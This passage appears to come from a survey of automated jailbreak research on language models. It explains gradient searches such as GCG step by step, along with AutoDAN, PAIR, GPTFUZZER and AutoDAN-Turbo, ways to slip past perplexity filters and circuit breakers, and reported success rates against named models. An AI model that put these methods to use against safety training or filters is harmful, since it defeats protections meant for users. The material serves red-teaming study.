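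A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can take about 10⁹⁰ forms, which is too many to test. Even testing every single-token substitution would take 640,000 runs of the model, and a search usually needs hundreds of substitutions.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four subjects. Running the model forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient was enough to estimate the effect of every possible character change, without testing each one. In a story about the 100th birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" moved the classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

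HotFlip combines several changes using beam search, which keeps a few promising partial solutions at each stage instead of only the best one. With beam search, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when only wrong answers with at least 90% confidence counted as successes.

Wallace and colleagues applied the same estimate to whole tokens. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, then

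estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · gradient

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. The search favours the token with the lowest total. This is a first-order approximation because it assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate measured at the starting point.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current token is at (0, 0) and the gradient of the loss there is (1, −2). The three possible replacements are at (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). For the first, the estimated change in loss is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1. The table also gives the true change, assuming the loss at (x, y) differs from the starting loss by x − 2y + 0.75y³, which has this gradient at (0, 0).

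| Replacement | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | −0.25 |
| (0, 2) | −4 | +2 |
| (2, 0) | +2 | +2 |

The rule chooses (0, 2), which increases the loss, while (1, 1) would have reduced it slightly. The cubic term has no slope at the starting point, so it doesn't affect the gradient there, but it adds 6 to the loss at (0, 2). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and tokens are far apart, so errors like this are common.

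### One trigger for a whole dataset

HotFlip changes one input at a time. Wallace and colleagues wanted a single trigger that would work on any input from a dataset, so they averaged the loss:

best trigger = the trigger that minimises the average, over inputs t, of loss(target output, model(trigger + t))

The search starts with a trigger such as "the the the" in front of a batch of inputs. It averages the gradient over the batch, uses it to estimate the effect of every token at each position, and makes a shortlist. It then runs the model on the shortlisted triggers, keeps those with the lowest true loss, and repeats the process on more inputs. Another method, closer to image attacks, took a small step through the embedding space and then moved to the nearest real token, but it took longer to converge on a trigger.

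The first target was a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers excluded words that already express an opinion, since putting "awful" in front of a positive review would prove little. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

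The trigger "nobody" came from tests on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. One model correctly recognised 89.5% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. With any of the five best single-word triggers, it recognised less than 2% of them. Accuracy on pairs whose sentences contradict each other fell by only 8 percentage points on average. For a question-answering model, the search found triggers that made the model give a chosen answer to 44–48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 32% of "why" questions.

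These results are now mainly of historical interest. The classifiers were small models trained for a single task, and many had learned crude shortcuts from their training data. They also had no safety training for a trigger to overcome.

The 2019 search needed example inputs as well as the model. According to *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021), it used 900 film reviews and 9,000 sentence pairs, which a real attacker might not have. *MINIMAL* instead used gradients to generate artificial inputs that the model confidently assigned to one class, then searched for triggers on those. With 300 artificial reviews, it found a trigger that cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as a trigger found with real reviews. But both triggers contained the word "useless", so this was an easier test than the one that barred opinion words.

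On such an easy test, the gradient may matter little. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the film-review attack, allowing opinion words in the trigger. The gradient-guided search cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Drawing words at random and keeping those with the best measured effect cut it to 11.3%, and typing "bad bad bad" cut it to 37.8%. When many words in the vocabulary would work, testing a random sample finds some of them.

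### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

Jailbreaking a chat model is harder because far fewer token sequences work. In 2023, some researchers reported that automatic search could not do it reliably. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) then introduced a gradient search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Almost all of GCG's parts already existed, and the researchers credit its success to how they combined them.

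The attacker first chooses what text to optimise for. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is how the novel ends" for the library chatbot that must not reveal endings. They expected that a model that had written this much would usually continue with the answer. Wei and colleagues' agreeable phrase exploited the same tendency, but they had to ask the model for it in words. Optimising for a complete forbidden answer would require the attacker to know the answer in advance and force the model to use that exact wording. Optimising only for the first word, "Sure", could produce a useless suffix, such as one that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

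With the usual settings, GCG then works as follows:

1. It adds a meaningless 20-token suffix to the request and calculates the loss on the target opening.
2. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions, and keeps the best 256 for each position. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random. Each produces a suffix that differs from the current one by a single token.
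4. It runs the model on all 512 suffixes and measures the true loss for each.
5. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and returns to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

The method is "greedy" because it always takes the best available option, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. Step 4 protects it from errors like the one in the toy example. The gradient would still put (0, 2) on the shortlist, but a test would show that it raises the loss. Since the gradient only has to suggest candidates, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a prediction of the gradient that takes less computation, and leaves the tests unchanged.

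GCG can still miss the best swap because it tests only a tenth of its shortlist in each round. The published algorithm also adopts the best of the 512 new suffixes even if the current one is better, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

Most of the computation goes into testing candidate suffixes. Optimising one 20-token suffix against one request takes 500 rounds of 512 tests, or 256,000 evaluations, plus 500 gradient calculations. Testing all 640,000 single-token swaps in every round would take 1,250 times as many evaluations.

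To make a universal suffix, GCG adds up the gradients and losses over several requests. It starts with one request and includes another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. A round with 25 requests can take up to 25 times as many evaluations as a round with one.

GCG's closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, also uses the gradient to shortlist changes and then tests them, but it decides in advance which position to change in each round, whereas GCG considers every position. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests on two chat models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In one task, the model had to output an exact harmful string, so success was unambiguous. In the other two, it had to make a reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request.

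| Success rate | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Vicuna: GCG | Llama 2: AutoPrompt | Llama 2: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 exact strings, one suffix each | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| 100 requests, one suffix each | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| 100 new requests, one universal suffix | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Considering all positions made little difference where Vicuna was already easy to jailbreak, but a large one on the harder tasks. Oddly, on Llama 2 a universal suffix worked on a larger share of new requests than individually optimised suffixes did on the requests they were made for. This may be because optimising over many requests rules out suffixes that exploit a quirk of a single request.

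### What a readable trigger costs

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter can catch them. An attacker can add a penalty for improbable text to the loss, but the search then has to optimise two objectives at once.

Guo and colleagues had built such a penalty into GBDA, an attack on text classifiers that predates GCG. It avoids the problem of discrete tokens by working with blends. Each position holds a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, such as 60% "good" and 40% "fine", and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. The probabilities can change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent works. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise and uses a "temperature" setting to control how close each blend comes to a single token. The full loss has three parts:

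loss = failure to mislead the classifier + a × improbability of the text + b × difference in meaning from the original

The attacker sets a and b to control how much weight fluency and similarity get. After the optimisation, GBDA samples tokens from the probabilities and checks whether the resulting text works as an attack.

GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on news stories from 95.1% to 2.5% when it could draw up to 100 versions of each story, and it took about 20 seconds per story. Without the fluency penalty, the altered stories contained invented words such as "accessrage". The penalty made the substitutions more grammatical, as when "the European Commission" became "the eurozone Union". Raising b kept the altered stories more similar to the originals, but the attacker then had to try more versions to reach the same success rate on other models. Converting the tokens to text and back changed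 about 2% of them (for example, "jui" and "cy" came back as "juic" and "y"), but this seldom made an attack fail.

Blends did badly against chat models. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the blend-based method GBDA never produced an exact harmful string, and it succeeded on only 4% of single requests on Vicuna and none on Llama 2. This is probably because a blend can work well even when no sequence of real tokens near it does. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) still uses blends in its Soft-GCG method, mainly for speed.

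*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also makes readable suffixes, but it writes them from left to right, as a language model does, instead of repeatedly revising a suffix of fixed length. (It is unrelated to the genetic algorithm of the same name that Geh and colleagues tested.) It scores each candidate for the next token by adding a gradient-based estimate of how much the token would help the jailbreak to the token's log probability given the text so far. It then tests the best candidates exactly, much as GCG does, but keeps readability as part of the score.

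Adding the readability and jailbreak scores gives the search more freedom to choose a token where several would read naturally. Many words could naturally follow "by", so the jailbreak score largely determines which one is used. After "by inject", almost the only natural continuation is "ing", so the readability score determines the choice.

Zhu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with GCG and with a version of GCG that includes a perplexity penalty. They set a perplexity filter at a level that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary user prompts. These are the average results for universal suffixes on Vicuna 7B, tested on 25 new requests:

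| Method | Perplexity of suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Making prompts readable lowered AutoDAN's success rate by about 8 percentage points when there was no filter. Penalising perplexity in GCG lowered its success rate slightly more, and the filter still blocked most of its suffixes. AutoDAN's text was more predictable than ordinary user prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126, so a filter strict enough to stop it would block most legitimate users.

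Readability may reduce success by more than was measured, because AutoDAN's suffixes could grow much longer than the 20 tokens allowed for GCG, and longer triggers tend to be stronger. The researchers also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which by their own check overestimated success on Vicuna by about 10%. But readability seemed to help when there were few requests to optimise on. With suffixes optimised on just one request, AutoDAN succeeded on 77.6% of the new requests and GCG on 44.0%.

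Triggers can also be made readable without weakening them if the task is easy enough. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed only common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and added a perplexity penalty. Their best readable trigger cut accuracy on positive film reviews to 4%, lower than the unconstrained search did. Insulting phrases are normal English, and the classifier had learned to treat them as signs of a bad review.

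### Results on newer models

GCG does much worse on some newer models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on three models with downloadable weights, using harmful requests from the same collection as Zou and colleagues. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of requests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and only 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded more often with requests for harmful code, at 12.3%.

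Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, arguing that a larger model's loss is harder to optimise. They may be right, but the three models come from three developers with different safety training, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Each run also tested only 20,000 candidates (200 rounds of 100), less than a twelfth of GCG's usual number, so the 4.0% is a low estimate of what the method could achieve.

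*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports another weak result. The study optimised a universal suffix on 25 requests and scored the replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.28 on new requests. Even on the requests used for optimisation, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged only 0.049 and the 32B version 0.026. The Qwen models agreed to help but then wrote about something else, such as fitness tips.

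Gradient search did better in the largest comparison. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 existing methods, mostly descendants of GCG, and gave each the same amount of computation. One task was to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, label harmful requests as safe. The best existing method, I-GCG, succeeded on 19 of 40 new requests (47.5%) with a suffix optimised on a single other request. The second task was to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, output one particular word. The best existing method, after careful tuning, succeeded on 82% of 50 instructions. Search algorithms designed by AI agents reached 80% on the first task and 100% on the second.

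So size alone doesn't protect a model, since a 70-billion-parameter model with special training still failed most of the time. But the tasks differ. *Claudini*'s attacks needed a short, fixed output that the attacker could write down exactly, whereas Tan and colleagues needed a full harmful answer. GCG optimises only the opening of that answer.

### When the estimate misleads the search

GCG's ranking has a flaw that testing does not entirely remove. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that the estimate conflates how closely a swap follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest with how far it moves. A distant token can therefore score well even if most of the movement is perpendicular to that direction.

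Suppose the toy example had a fourth token at (4, 6). Its estimated change in loss is 4 − 12 = −8, twice the estimated drop for (0, 2). But the loss falls fastest in the direction (−1, 2), and the move to (4, 6) is about 60 degrees off that direction, compared with 27 degrees for (0, 2). The first-order estimate is also less reliable over longer distances, and in this example the swap would raise the true loss by 154. If such tokens fill the shortlist, GCG wastes its tests on them. TAO-Attack therefore first selects the tokens whose directions are closest to that of steepest descent, then favours larger steps among them.

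With this change and a new loss, TAO-Attack succeeded on 100% of requests on three older models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, where GCG succeeded on 54%. I-GCG also reached 100% on all three, so this test no longer distinguishes the best methods. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, *Claudini* measured success rates of 30% for TAO-Attack and 48% for I-GCG.

The search can also get stuck because GCG always takes the best immediate step, and sometimes a suffix can be improved only by making two swaps together. Tan and colleagues tried simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a slightly worse suffix. On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the success rate as judged by GPT-4o did not clearly improve. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead run many short searches and continue the most promising ones. They also object to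 averaging the loss over requests, because the average can fall as the suffix gets even better at easy requests while making no progress on hard ones. Their method gives the hard requests more weight, and it raised the success rates of several GCG variants while taking less time.

Reducing the loss on one request does not necessarily produce a trigger that works on others. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the three best existing methods reached losses of 0.01 to 0.03 on the request they were optimising, but 0.9 to 1.2 on new requests. Their solutions were too specific to the original request. The best algorithms designed by agents had higher losses on that request, 0.13 and 0.30, but much lower losses than the existing methods on new ones.

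### When the target text is wrong

A more basic problem is that a model can begin with "Sure, here is" and still not help. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labelled every reply by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, and usually wrote the target opening and then stopped, or gave an off-topic or sarcastic answer.

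The researchers found that attacks with a lower final loss led to fewer refusals but hardly any more successes. They then skipped the search and wrote the target opening directly into each model's reply, which is the best result any search algorithm could achieve on that target. The models still usually failed to give a complete, relevant answer, which is strong evidence that the search algorithm is not to blame.

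Some models are also unlikely to produce the fixed wording. Llama 3 tends to open with "Here" and seldom with "Sure", so part of GCG's optimisation goes towards forcing an unlikely style. Zhu and colleagues collected possible openings from models without safety training and selected those that the target model was likely to write and then follow with a full answer. Changing only the target text raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. The researchers conclude that safety training had taught the model to recover from familiar openings, but that this did not generalise to others.

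Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, do away with the fixed target altogether. They give an example in which GCG brought the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, yet the model completed the reply harmlessly. In their version, the model writes several replies to the current prompt, a judge scores how harmful each one is, and the search makes the above-average replies more likely and the others less likely. The aim is now

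maximise the average harmfulness of the replies that the model would actually give

This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B for a standard set of harmful requests. The gain was larger against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content, where the success rate rose from 2% to 50%. Tests with ordinary GCG alone would have made this defence look nearly unbreakable. The new aim also has drawbacks, because the model has to write whole replies during the search, and a search that optimises a judge's score may exploit the judge's mistakes.

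A low GCG success rate is weak evidence that a model is safe. There may be no effective suffix, or the search may have been too short or used the wrong target text.

### The need for weights

All these methods need white-box access, which outsiders do not have to the leading commercial models, so none of the results above come from running gradient search directly on one of today's strongest models. Developers can run the search on their own models, and they can automate it for every new version because GCG and its descendants require no skill at persuasion. Outsiders have to use a suffix optimised on another model, which may not transfer, or a search that relies only on the target's replies.

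## Where attackers get knowledge from outside the target model

Attackers without access to a commercial model's weights cannot run a gradient search on it, so they get ideas for prompts from the model's replies and from external knowledge. This external knowledge comes from five main sources.

Knowledge of language and culture lets a writer choose a euphemism, a tone of authority or a kind of story in which a request seems normal. Facts about the world let a writer describe something without words that a model or filter would recognise. Knowledge of how an application is built matters for prompt injection, since the job candidate in David C's example had to guess that a recruiter's system would pass the CV to a language model. Wei and colleagues tried Base64 because of what they knew about how models are trained. Earlier attacks give a newcomer something to copy or improve.

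Most attacks use several of these sources at once, so an overall success rate doesn't show which of them mattered. Experiments that remove one source are more informative, but few studies include them.

### Quiz writers against a computer

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions that people could answer but computers could not. The questions were for Quizbowl, in which two teams listen to a question several sentences long and can interrupt as soon as somebody knows the answer. The clues start hard and get easier. Computers can do well on ordinary questions without understanding much. For example, the word "martensite" appeared only in questions about steel, so a program could answer "steel" whenever the word came up.

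While a writer typed, the screen showed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. For a neural network, the program estimated the influence of each word as

importance = gradient of the prediction · embedding of the word

This is HotFlip's approximation, applied to removing a word instead of replacing it. The writers therefore had some of the benefit of white-box access. The gradient showed them which words to change, but they had to choose the replacements themselves.

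In the study's worked example, a writer begins a question on Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed the composer the music behind his "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". The model answers correctly after six words. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and describes him instead as an archivist in Vienna, and the model guesses Chopin. When a later sentence gives the title of the work, the model answers correctly again, so the writer translates the title into German. The display shows the writer which phrases to avoid, but the writer has to know or look up Pohl's job and the German title.

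In all, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a search-based system that matched words with past questions and 406 against a small neural network. As a fairness check, experienced players answered 60 of the new questions mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions. They got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones.

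The computers did much worse on the new questions. One neural network that no writer had targeted got 54.1% of ordinary questions right, but 32.4% of those written against the search-based system. Studio Ousia's quiz program, the best at the time, had beaten an expert team 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions, but lost to a comparable team 300 to 30 on the new ones.

The researchers sorted a random sample of 100 questions by what made them hard for a computer, putting some in more than one category:

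| Technique | Share | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | Rewording a familiar clue so that it no longer matches past questions |
| New clue | 26% | Mentioning a critic's remark about the price of eggs in a play |
| Several steps of reasoning | 25% | Describing Abraham Lincoln as the man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech |
| Combining known clues | 15% | Identifying the Native American leader Tecumseh by the battle in which he died |
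| Misleading type of answer | 7% | Opening a question on Bill Clinton with his appearance in a film, so that the model expects an actor |
| Logic or arithmetic | 5% | Asking for the number 150 greater than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae |

Paraphrasing depends mainly on knowledge of language, while most of the other techniques need facts. The writers were also good at changing questions while keeping them valid, which automatic methods could not do at the time. A paraphrasing network tested on Quizbowl questions produced valid paraphrases only 3% of the time.

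It is harder to judge how much the display helped. Editing the highlighted words often fooled the search-based system, and several writers said the display was most useful for revealing clues that had appeared too often before. But one writer kept editing the highlighted words without fooling the neural network, and gave up. The results can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of trying to fool a computer, because the researchers compared the new questions with ordinary ones, whose writers had not been trying to do so.

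### What people contribute to gradient search

Gradient search chooses each token using the target model's own gradients, but people still supply outside knowledge when they decide what it should aim for and avoid. In their film-review tests, Wallace, Feng and colleagues used an existing list of opinion words to exclude trivial triggers. For the question-answering tests, they chose the planted answers themselves.

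They relied on people more heavily when they attacked GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. They wanted a trigger that would make GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user had typed. A good generator continues the user's text, so no single output could serve as the target for every input. The search instead tried to make a whole set of racist example texts more likely, by minimising the average of

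Σ log(1 − p(token | trigger, user's text, earlier tokens of the example))

where the sum runs over the tokens of an example. Each term falls as the model gives the token a higher probability.

The researchers first used racist tweets as the examples and other tweets as the users' texts. They then found that 30 short racist statements they wrote by hand gave similar results, even without user texts. The search used the gradient to select every token of the trigger, but its examples of racist content were sentences that people had written.

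GCG depends on people too, because a person must choose its target text, and the original choice made it less effective on newer models. A person's theory about how models behave can therefore limit a search even if that person doesn't write the prompt.

### How an attacking model uses what it knows

By 2023, language models could write fluent, varied English, so an attacking model could take over much of the work that the quiz writers had done. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced the best-known version, PAIR. Suppose its goal is to get the library chatbot described earlier to reveal the ending of a novel. PAIR repeats four steps:

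1. The attacking model reads its instructions and the goal, and proposes a prompt. It might pose as a teacher preparing a lesson on the novel.
2. The program sends this prompt to the target, which has no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge, here another language model, reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded.
4. If it failed, the attacking model receives the reply and the score, writes an assessment of the attempt and revises the prompt. It might now pose as somebody who has finished the book and wants to discuss the last chapter.

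PAIR usually runs 30 separate conversations for each request, with up to three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. Using Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights, as the attacking model, PAIR found a successful prompt for 88% of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna 13B and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2.1.

PAIR gets external knowledge from the attacking model's instructions, as well as from what that model learned from human writing. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority, which are categories from earlier research on persuasion. Each version also contains sample prompts, possible replies and explanations of why the prompts might work. The role-play instructions produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna.

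The researchers also tested removing parts of the instructions. Without the sample prompts, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%, and the attacking model's prompts became more direct and less inventive. Without the written assessments, it fell to 87%. The same two models scored 88% in the main experiment, so the drop of six percentage points may be due to chance, but the drop of 17 is harder to explain that way. The version without samples still named a persuasion technique for the attacking model to use.

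PAIR's feedback loop may matter less than its design suggests. Successful prompts most often came on the first or second query of a conversation, and further revisions brought diminishing returns. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, the attacking model got stuck repeating itself. When the first query succeeds, the attacking model has not yet seen any response from the target, so the prompt draws only on the attacking model's training and instructions.

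A more capable attacking model did not always find more jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 found them for 69% of the requests, compared with 78% for the much smaller Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it, and that it was harder to make GPT-3.5 follow the required format.

### Genetic search and reinforcement learning

PAIR starts afresh with every request, whereas genetic algorithms can carry successful prompts forward in their pool to later requests.

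*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it altered inputs until one makes it crash. The program alters jailbreak templates, which are texts with a gap for the forbidden question. In each round, it selects a template and asks ChatGPT to rephrase, shorten or extend it, combine it with another, or write a new one in the same style. It then tests the new template on the target model and keeps it if a small trained classifier labels the attack successful.

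The program has to balance reusing successful templates against trying neglected ones. A standard rule for this gives each template the score

score = average success so far + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where N is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the program has selected this template, and c is a constant that sets the weight given to exploration. After 100 rounds with c = 1, a template that averages 0.5 over 40 selections scores 0.97, while one that averages 0.2 over three selections scores 1.72. The program would therefore try the second one next.

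Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still concentrate on templates derived from a few early successes, so they replaced it with a tree search that spreads its attempts more widely. The best template found with the tree search for Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 60% of 100 questions, compared with 55% under the standard rule and 37% with random selection.

The genetic algorithm AutoDAN, which Geh and colleagues included in their comparison, also starts from a human-written jailbreak. It favours versions that make the desired opening of the response more probable, so it needs the target model's probabilities as well as its text. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested how varied AutoDAN's successful prompts were on four models. AutoDAN found a successful prompt for most of the 159 requests, but rarely found a second one clearly different from the first.

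Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights. The model writes prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of prompt more likely, so a tactic learned on one request can help with the next. The external knowledge comes from the model that training starts with and from whoever decides what the judge should reward.

### What happens without the human templates

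Yu and colleagues started with 77 human-written templates. These were already very effective on ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B, and the best one worked on 99% of the questions on both models. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best template worked on only 20% of the questions, 47 templates worked on none, and no template worked on 46 of the 100 questions.

The researchers then varied the program's starting templates. In one test, the program had up to 500 queries for each of the 46 resistant questions. In another, it had 50,000 queries in total to find templates that worked across all 100 questions.

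| Starting templates | Resistant questions solved | Average queries | Success with best template | Success with best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked on Llama 2 | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had failed on Llama 2 | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Starting from good human templates, the attack needed far fewer queries and succeeded on more than twice as many of the resistant questions. With the larger budget, however, it did almost as well starting from the templates that had failed. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method works even from a poor start.

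But at least 44 of the 47 templates that failed on Llama 2 had worked on ChatGPT, where only three of the 77 templates failed on every question. They contained proven human techniques that Llama 2 was better protected against. Every version of the experiment started with human templates, and ChatGPT, which altered them, had its own knowledge of how people write. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to choose good templates, but not how much it helps to have human templates compared with having none.

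### Tactics from chat logs

People also try to jailbreak chatbots without any researcher asking them to. *WildTeaming at Scale* collected tactics from two large public collections of conversations. The researchers read about 200 suspicious prompts and identified 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then used these as a guide to label almost 17,000 prompts and name any new tactics it found. This produced about 105,000 instances, which fell into 5,688 groups after near-duplicates were removed. Some tactics, such as putting a content warning in front of the harmful material or hiding the harm in a joke, had not been systematically documented before.

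The study found more variety in users' prompts than in those produced by attacking models. The raw number of groups is misleading, because the study labelled 42 times as many user prompts as PAIR prompts, and a larger sample will usually contain more groups. The average number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison, at 6.3 for users and 4.6 for PAIR.

WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and asks an attacking model to rewrite a request using them. Two filters then remove prompts that have drifted off the subject or lost their harmful meaning. To measure variety, the study gave each method 30 tries. It then averaged the shares of requests for which the method found at least one, two, three, four and five different successful prompts. On GPT-4, WildTeaming scored 60.1 and PAIR scored 44.9, although they found at least one successful prompt for similar shares of requests (79.9%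 and 78.6%).

The researchers also varied the number of tactics in a smaller test of 41 requests on Vicuna 7B. With one tactic picked at random, the attack succeeded on 95.1% of the requests and scored 65.4 for variety. With four, it succeeded on 92.7%, or one fewer request, and scored 80.5. Extra human tactics added variety without making success more likely.

All of these runs used at least one tactic. PAIR scored 97.6% and 56.1 on the same requests, but it has its own human-written instructions, so it is not equivalent to WildTeaming without human material. The measure of variety also compares the prompts' wording, so two prompts count as different if their sentence embeddings are far enough apart, even if both exploit the same weakness.

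### A library that starts empty

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether automation needs human tactics, because its attacking model starts with no list of strategies. The method differs from both methods called AutoDAN. The attacking model first tries 50 requests using whatever approaches it can generate, and a scoring model rates the replies. The program then compares pairs of attempts. If one scored higher, another model describes what that attempt did differently, and the program stores the description as a strategy.

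The program stores each strategy with the target's reply that came before the improvement. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program retrieves the strategies that helped before. If one of them raised the score by more than five points, the attacking model uses it directly. If the gains were between two and five, the attacking model may combine several. If none reached two, the program prompts the attacking model to avoid those strategies and find a different one.

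With Llama 3 70B as the attacking model and up to 150 tries per request, this method succeeded on an average of 57.7% of 400 harmful requests across eight models, including 88.5% on a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. When Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from published papers, the success rate rose from 88.5% to 93.4% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 34.3% to 39.4% on Llama 2 7B Chat.

With a smaller attacking model, Gemma 7B, adding the seven strategies apparently produced a larger gain on GPT-4 Turbo, from 73.8% to 81.9%. But Liu and colleagues elsewhere report 83.8% for the same attack without the strategies, and by that figure adding them made the attack slightly worse. The other gains were about five percentage points or less, so a library that the program built for itself was nearly as good as one that also included the published strategies.

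This is good evidence that nobody has to write the tactics down, but not that the program invented them. Liu and colleagues' example strategy combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from satisfied users, as advertisers have done for generations. Llama 3's training text would have included many examples of this technique, and may have included discussions of jailbreaks too. The program found which familiar forms of persuasion affect a particular target.

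### Borrowing a film plot

Attackers can also add outside material to a prompt. *Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context* (2024) builds a prompt from a harmful request, a short "adversarial insertion" and the overview of a film. GPT-3.5 makes the insertion by turning a meaningless suffix into an ordinary English phrase. The film overview gives the target a setting and vocabulary for its reply, so a harmful answer can look like part of a story.

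A follow-up, *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts* (2024), used the same three parts against a compressed version of Llama 2 7B Chat and reported that the readable prompts still worked. It instructed the rewriting model to convert the suffix, not paraphrase it.

Little of the original optimisation probably survives this conversion, because the ordinary words give the target different tokens from those the search chose. The new phrase may work because GPT-3.5 wrote something persuasive, using the suffix as little more than a source of words. The film overview may help because of its story, or only because it surrounds the request with harmless text. Replacing it with an equally long text that tells no story, such as a description of a building, would help separate these two explanations.

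### AI agents that design the search

The agents in *Claudini* used external knowledge to write programs that search for adversarial prompts, whereas PAIR's attacking model writes the prompts itself. Each agent started with the code and results of 33 published methods. It wrote a new version, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, examined the result and tried again, typically about 100 times.

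Much of this work involved finding 15 tokens that would make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so progress on them has to come from better optimisation. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a conventional tuning program, to try 100 settings for each of 25 existing methods, and the best loss it reached was 1.41. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat that with the sixth version of its algorithm and reached 0.12 with the 82nd.

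The researchers also repeated the experiment with only GCG in the library. The table gives the lowest loss that each agent reached on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Agent | All 33 methods | GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

The strongest published method had a loss of 3.78 on this task before any tuning. Without the library, GPT-5.5 did worse than this untuned method, while Claude Opus 4.6 did better than it but worse than Optuna.

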